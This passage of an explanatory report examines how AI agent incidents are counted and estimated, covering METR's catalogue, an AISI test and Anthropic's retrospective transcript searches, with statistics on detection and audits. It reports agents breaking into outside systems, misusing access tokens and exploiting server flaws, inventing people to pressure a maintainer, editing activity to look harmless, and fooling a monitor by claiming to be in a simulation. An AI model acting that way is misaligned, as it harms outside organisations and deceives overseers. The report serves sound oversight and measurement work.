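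The choice of sources can shape a retrospective count as much as the events do. METR took 18 of its 44 documented incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's public system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that wished to stay anonymous. The sevenfold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI mostly reflects how much each company published, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's models behave worse.

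METR also notes that no agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to erase evidence from its logs. This is mildly reassuring, but an incident in which an agent did so would probably never have entered the catalogue.

### How the unit changes the total

AISI's test gives four different totals:

| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 |
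| Models that took such actions | 2 of 7 |
| Incidents that AISI declared | 1 |

AISI explains that most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained attempt to get its code accepted, so they were not separate incidents. That agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer for approval. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The AI Incident Database appears to file AISI's report and the news coverage under a single entry.

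Each unit suits a different purpose. A researcher studying how agents deceive people would want the 19 actions, while a responder handling the case needs only one file. For a rate, the run is the natural unit, because each run either contains an unsanctioned action or doesn't. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives about 0.16 actions per run. A reader could mistake this for 16 per cent of runs, but only 8 per cent of runs contained an unsanctioned action.

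#### Why ten in 122 is not a general rate

Eurasia Review's op-ed *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against reading this figure as a failure rate for commercial AI. Companies do not normally sell these models with the cyber classifiers turned off, and ordinary users do not usually give them hacking exercises. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, since agents sometimes acted the same way even when they had the instructions they needed.

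The overall figure also combines models that behaved very differently. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 35 runs and two actions, both in the same run. If each run used a single model, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) and Sol in one of 35 (3 per cent).

The runs affected one another, so even these rates are less certain than they would be from the same number of independent runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, which hosts the software project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Some of the nine runs may therefore reflect one agent's idea spreading to others, and repeating the test could produce a very different number.

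#### Runs, incidents and database entries

Anthropic's break-ins count as four incidents or seven runs, because four runs of one evaluation attacked the same company. Counting affected machines would give a larger total, since the PyPI package alone was installed on 15 systems. Counting faults to repair might give only one, the open internet connection in the same partner's evaluations.

The gap can be far wider in public databases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. But some of the 2025 entries cover many conversations, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Neither figure is a sound measure of the change. The sixfold rise comes from giving an entry about thousands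 of people the same weight as an entry about one, and the larger rise depends on a few entries that had no equivalent the year before.

### Anthropic's search in order

Anthropic's retrospective count grew in stages, as the company searched more records and lowered the severity of what it reported:

| Published in 2026 | Records searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | 141,006 evaluation runs | Three incidents in six runs |
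| 9 September | A batch that the July review had missed | A fourth incident, in one run |
| 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | The same four, and none of similar or worse severity |
| 9 October | Evaluations and internal use | Milder cases in four categories |

#### July

In July, Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 in AISI's test. We can infer little about the models from this difference, because AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas most of Anthropic's runs may never have reached it. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model both found an open connection and could not reach its intended target, but Anthropic has not published it.

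The 141,006 runs were also hard to interpret for other reasons. In a letter of 2 September, Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about which time period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered. Without the time period, nobody can calculate a monthly rate. He also asked whether the company could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

#### The missed batch

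A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It had relied on AI agents for its July search because there were many transcripts and it was in a hurry to disclose, and the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. The set was missing from the sampling frame, so even a perfect reading of the 141,006 runs would not have revealed the incident.

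SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a January 2026 incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 disabled its own target by giving it a network address that another machine already used. The model tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the setup prevented it. The model then reached the internet, gained administrator-level access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing budget.

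As of July, the earliest known case dated from April. Discovering the fourth incident raised the total and moved that date about three months earlier.

#### The wider scan

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subagents. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents.

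This search was much more thorough, but 481 million is not directly comparable with 141,006. The figures are in different units, since one run can produce several subagent logs. Anthropic's total also excludes AISI's test, even though one of Anthropic's models took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in it. The company plans to assess that test separately.

#### The October cases

Anthropic said it had found nothing "of similar or worse severity", which did not rule out milder cases. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that the company discovered several in late September. Anthropic published them on 9 October and described their impact as minimal.

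Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server's code and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. It also reports that Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query data that normally costs money. Both cases are much less serious than breaking into a security company, but they would probably count as control incidents under the federal definition if a coder considered them significant.

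The September and October reports used different thresholds, so they do not contradict each other. But someone who read only that the wider scan had found no other serious case could easily have concluded that nothing else had happened. A published count should therefore include the number of cases below the severity threshold, even if it gives no details of them.

### Why finding the same four incidents proves little

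The wider scan found all four incidents again, but four cases are too few to prove that it would have found any others. If a search has sensitivity s and the cases are independent, the chance of finding all four is s⁴. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

The usual way to express this is a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound, which is the sensitivity at which a perfect score would have a 5 per cent chance. For four out of four, this bound is the fourth root of 0.05, or about 47 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a search that finds slightly fewer than half of the incidents.

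Even that bound is generous because it assumes the four were a random sample of all such incidents. Earlier searches had already found them, so they were probably easier to find than average. Anthropic also knew what they looked like when it designed the scan.

The two stages could miss incidents for different reasons. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it could have passed over a transcript in which a tool hid the outside address. In the second stage, Claude could have misread a transcript, as one of Anthropic's offline monitors did when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. If each stage caught 90 per cent of the incidents that reached it, the two together would catch 81 per cent.

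A better test would be to plant known incidents among the transcripts, as airports do with baggage scans, and count how many the search finds. The search would have to find every one of 29 independently chosen examples to support a lower bound of 90 per cent on the share of incidents it detects. Anthropic could use its reruns of the break-ins as some of the examples, but it would need others with different methods, targets and wording.

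### Correcting an incomplete count

Three simple calculations can make a count more informative. Each depends on assumptions that agent records often violate.

#### When a search finds nothing

If a share p of runs contains an incident and the runs are independent, the chance of finding no incidents in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. A company that reads 1,000 randomly chosen runs and finds no incidents can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

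In AISI's test, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions. They had only 44 runs between them, so the upper bound on their combined rate is about 3/44, or 7 per cent, which is higher than the 3 per cent observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test therefore does not show that these five models are safer than Sol.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every incident. If they notice only 80 per cent, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × n), or about 0.38 per cent for 1,000 runs.

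#### When a monitor makes mistakes

The flags from a monitor include false alarms and leave out missed incidents. If the company knows the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for both:

estimated incident rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the false alarms that the monitor would raise if every run were harmless. The bottom line adjusts for the incidents it misses. Suppose a monitor with 80 per cent sensitivity flags 500 of 100,000 runs, a flag rate of 0.005:

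| Specificity | Calculation | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 0.003 / 0.798 | 376 |
| 99.7% | 0.002 / 0.797 | 251 |
| 99.6% | 0.001 / 0.796 | 126 |
| 99.5% | 0 / 0.795 | 0 |

Assuming a specificity of 99.6 per cent instead of 99.7 halves the estimate. Few companies know their monitor's specificity that precisely. Testing the monitor on 10,000 harmless runs would leave a margin of about a tenth of a percentage point either way, so a measured value of 99.7 per cent would be compatible with 126 to 376 incidents. At a specificity below 99.5 per cent, the formula gives a negative number, which is a sign that the test runs did not resemble the real ones.

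In this example the company would do better to read all 500 flags, which would take one person about 83 hours at ten minutes each. If 200 are real, the company can divide 200 by the sensitivity to estimate 250 incidents. The estimate no longer depends on specificity, but it still depends on sensitivity, which varies with the kind of incident.

#### When two records overlap

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping and marking some animals, releasing them, then trapping again and counting how many are marked. The same method works with two records of incidents. Suppose users report 30 incidents, a monitor detects 60, and 12 appear in both records. The users reported 12 of the monitor's 60, or one in five. If they also reported one in five of all incidents, there were 150 incidents in total.

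Chapman's estimator makes a small correction that matters when the overlap is small:

estimated total = (30 + 1) × (60 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 = 144

The two records contain 78 different incidents, so the estimate implies that about 66 more appear in neither.

The method assumes that appearing in one record does not make an incident more or less likely to appear in the other. Agent incidents rarely meet that condition. If users complain because the monitor alerted them, the records share more incidents, and an overlap of 20 instead of 12 lowers the estimate to 89. If users mostly notice incidents involving purchases and the monitor mostly detects those involving files, the records share fewer, and an overlap of five raises the estimate to 314.

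Dependence can also arise when neither record influences the other, because some incidents are easier for everybody to notice. The following example produces the same 30, 60 and 12:

| | Conspicuous | Quiet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 96 | 240 | 336 |
| Caught by the monitor | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Reported by users | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| In both records | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The true total is 336, but the estimator still gives 144. Applying it to each group separately gives 93 for the conspicuous incidents, which is close to the truth, and 90 for the quiet ones, which is far too low. But the company can at least see from the complete lack of overlap among the quiet incidents that it has almost no basis for estimating their number.

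Anthropic's two searches were not independent, so their overlap is almost no evidence of how many incidents remain unfound. The July review found three incidents. The wider scan, whose designers already knew about those three, found them again and one more. Chapman's estimator, which assumes independent searches, would give a total of exactly four and suggest that none remain. METR's agreement covers transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents. A fresh search by people who had not seen Anthropic's results would provide a much better second record.

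The estimate also depends on matching the records correctly. If the company failed to match three of the 12 shared incidents, it would count an overlap of nine and estimate 188.

### Reading a rising count

A rising total may mean that agents have become more harmful, that people are using more of them, or that somebody is searching harder for incidents. The table shows three ways a company's yearly total could rise from 10 to 40. It assumes that reviewers find every incident in the runs they search.

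| | Runs | Share searched | Incidents per 1,000 runs | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| More agents | 400,000 | 10% | 1 | 40 |
| More searching | 100,000 | 40% | 1 | 40 |
| More harmful agents | 100,000 | 10% | 4 | 40 |

If agents have become four times as likely to cause an incident, the company may need to withdraw them, but if it has only searched more for incidents, it should probably keep doing so.

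Mengesha and colleagues separate exposure, the opportunity for harm, from the rate of harm per unit of exposure. Their scheme then classifies a trend by the direction of each:

| | Harm per run falling | Harm per run rising |
|---|---|---|
| More runs | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Fewer runs | Receding | Concentrating |

A fifth category, "unclassifiable", covers trends that cannot be determined from the data. If the experts' plausible range for a figure spans more than a factor of 100, the researchers recommend giving no estimate. This is sensible, because an analyst under pressure to fill in the grid could otherwise place almost any agent incident under "escalating".

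They argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias affects both periods equally. If a company finds one in ten incidents every year and its records double, the real number has doubled too. But the bias was not stable in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic went from reviewing samples of transcripts to scanning hundreds of millions, and AISI began auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed. Recorded totals for 2026 would probably have risen even if the agents had behaved exactly as they did the year before.

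#### Misleading dates and denominators

Plotting incidents by date of disclosure can show a false surge. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July and one in September, but the one disclosed in September had happened first. A chart by date of occurrence would avoid this problem, but it would always show too few incidents in the most recent months, because some would not have been found yet. The counts for those months should rise as searches continue.

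A rate can also mislead when its denominator comes from the search itself. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins summarises the study of scheming on X as nearly 700 incidents in over 180,000 transcripts. A model had already selected those 180,000 posts as potentially relevant, so the resulting rate of about 0.4 per cent applies only to that selection. As a share of the 3.4 million posts that matched the original search, the rate is 0.02 per cent. Neither figure measures how often agents scheme, because nobody knows how many runs users completed without posting about them.

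The firm also reports the study's 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also measured a 1.7-fold rise in potentially relevant posts, and dividing the first figure by the second leaves a nearly threefold rise. Growing discussion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the number of posts is only a rough substitute for the number of agent runs.

#### Random audits

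A random audit can help separate these explanations. Each month, the company randomly selects a fixed number of the runs that its monitor passed. Reviewers examine them using the same rules and, where possible, the logs of the systems the agents acted on. The company uses the results to estimate how many incidents the monitor missed, then adds that number to the confirmed incidents among the flagged runs to estimate the total.

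Suppose the company strengthens its monitor between two years with 100,000 runs each:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged | 500 | 500 |
| Confirmed incidents among them | 40 | 80 |
| Unflagged runs audited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Incidents found in the audit | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated incidents among all unflagged runs | 60 | 20 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |

The recorded count doubled, but the estimated total stayed at 100, so the monitor most likely improved. The audit alone would also have been misleading, because its rate fell by two thirds without any change in how the agents behaved. If the number of runs had also changed, the company would need to divide each total by its number of runs before comparing them.

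These estimates are rough. If the audit finds three incidents, the 95 per cent range for the unflagged runs is about 12 to 175, and if it finds one, the range is about 1 to 111. Ranges that wide could easily obscure a real rise or fall. Each audit would also take more than 800 hours at ten minutes a transcript. The company could get more precise estimates from the same hours by sampling a larger share of runs from agents that can spend money or reach the internet and a smaller share from the rest, then weighting the results to match the full set of runs.

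Auditors, like coders, should not know the monitor's verdict, so the company can mix some flagged runs into the audit. Auditors can also miss incidents, so an audit that finds none puts an upper limit only on the number of incidents they would have recognised.

Random audits work best for fairly common problems, such as agents reading files they don't need, and are far less useful for rare break-ins. Anthropic's first-stage scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. If reviewers read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, the upper bound on the incident rate would be one in 1,000, so as many as 472,000 transcripts could still contain an incident. To lower that number to ten, they would have to read about 140 million and find nothing. For incidents that rare, a developer would learn more by planting known examples in the search and by asking the owners of outside systems to check their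 own logs.
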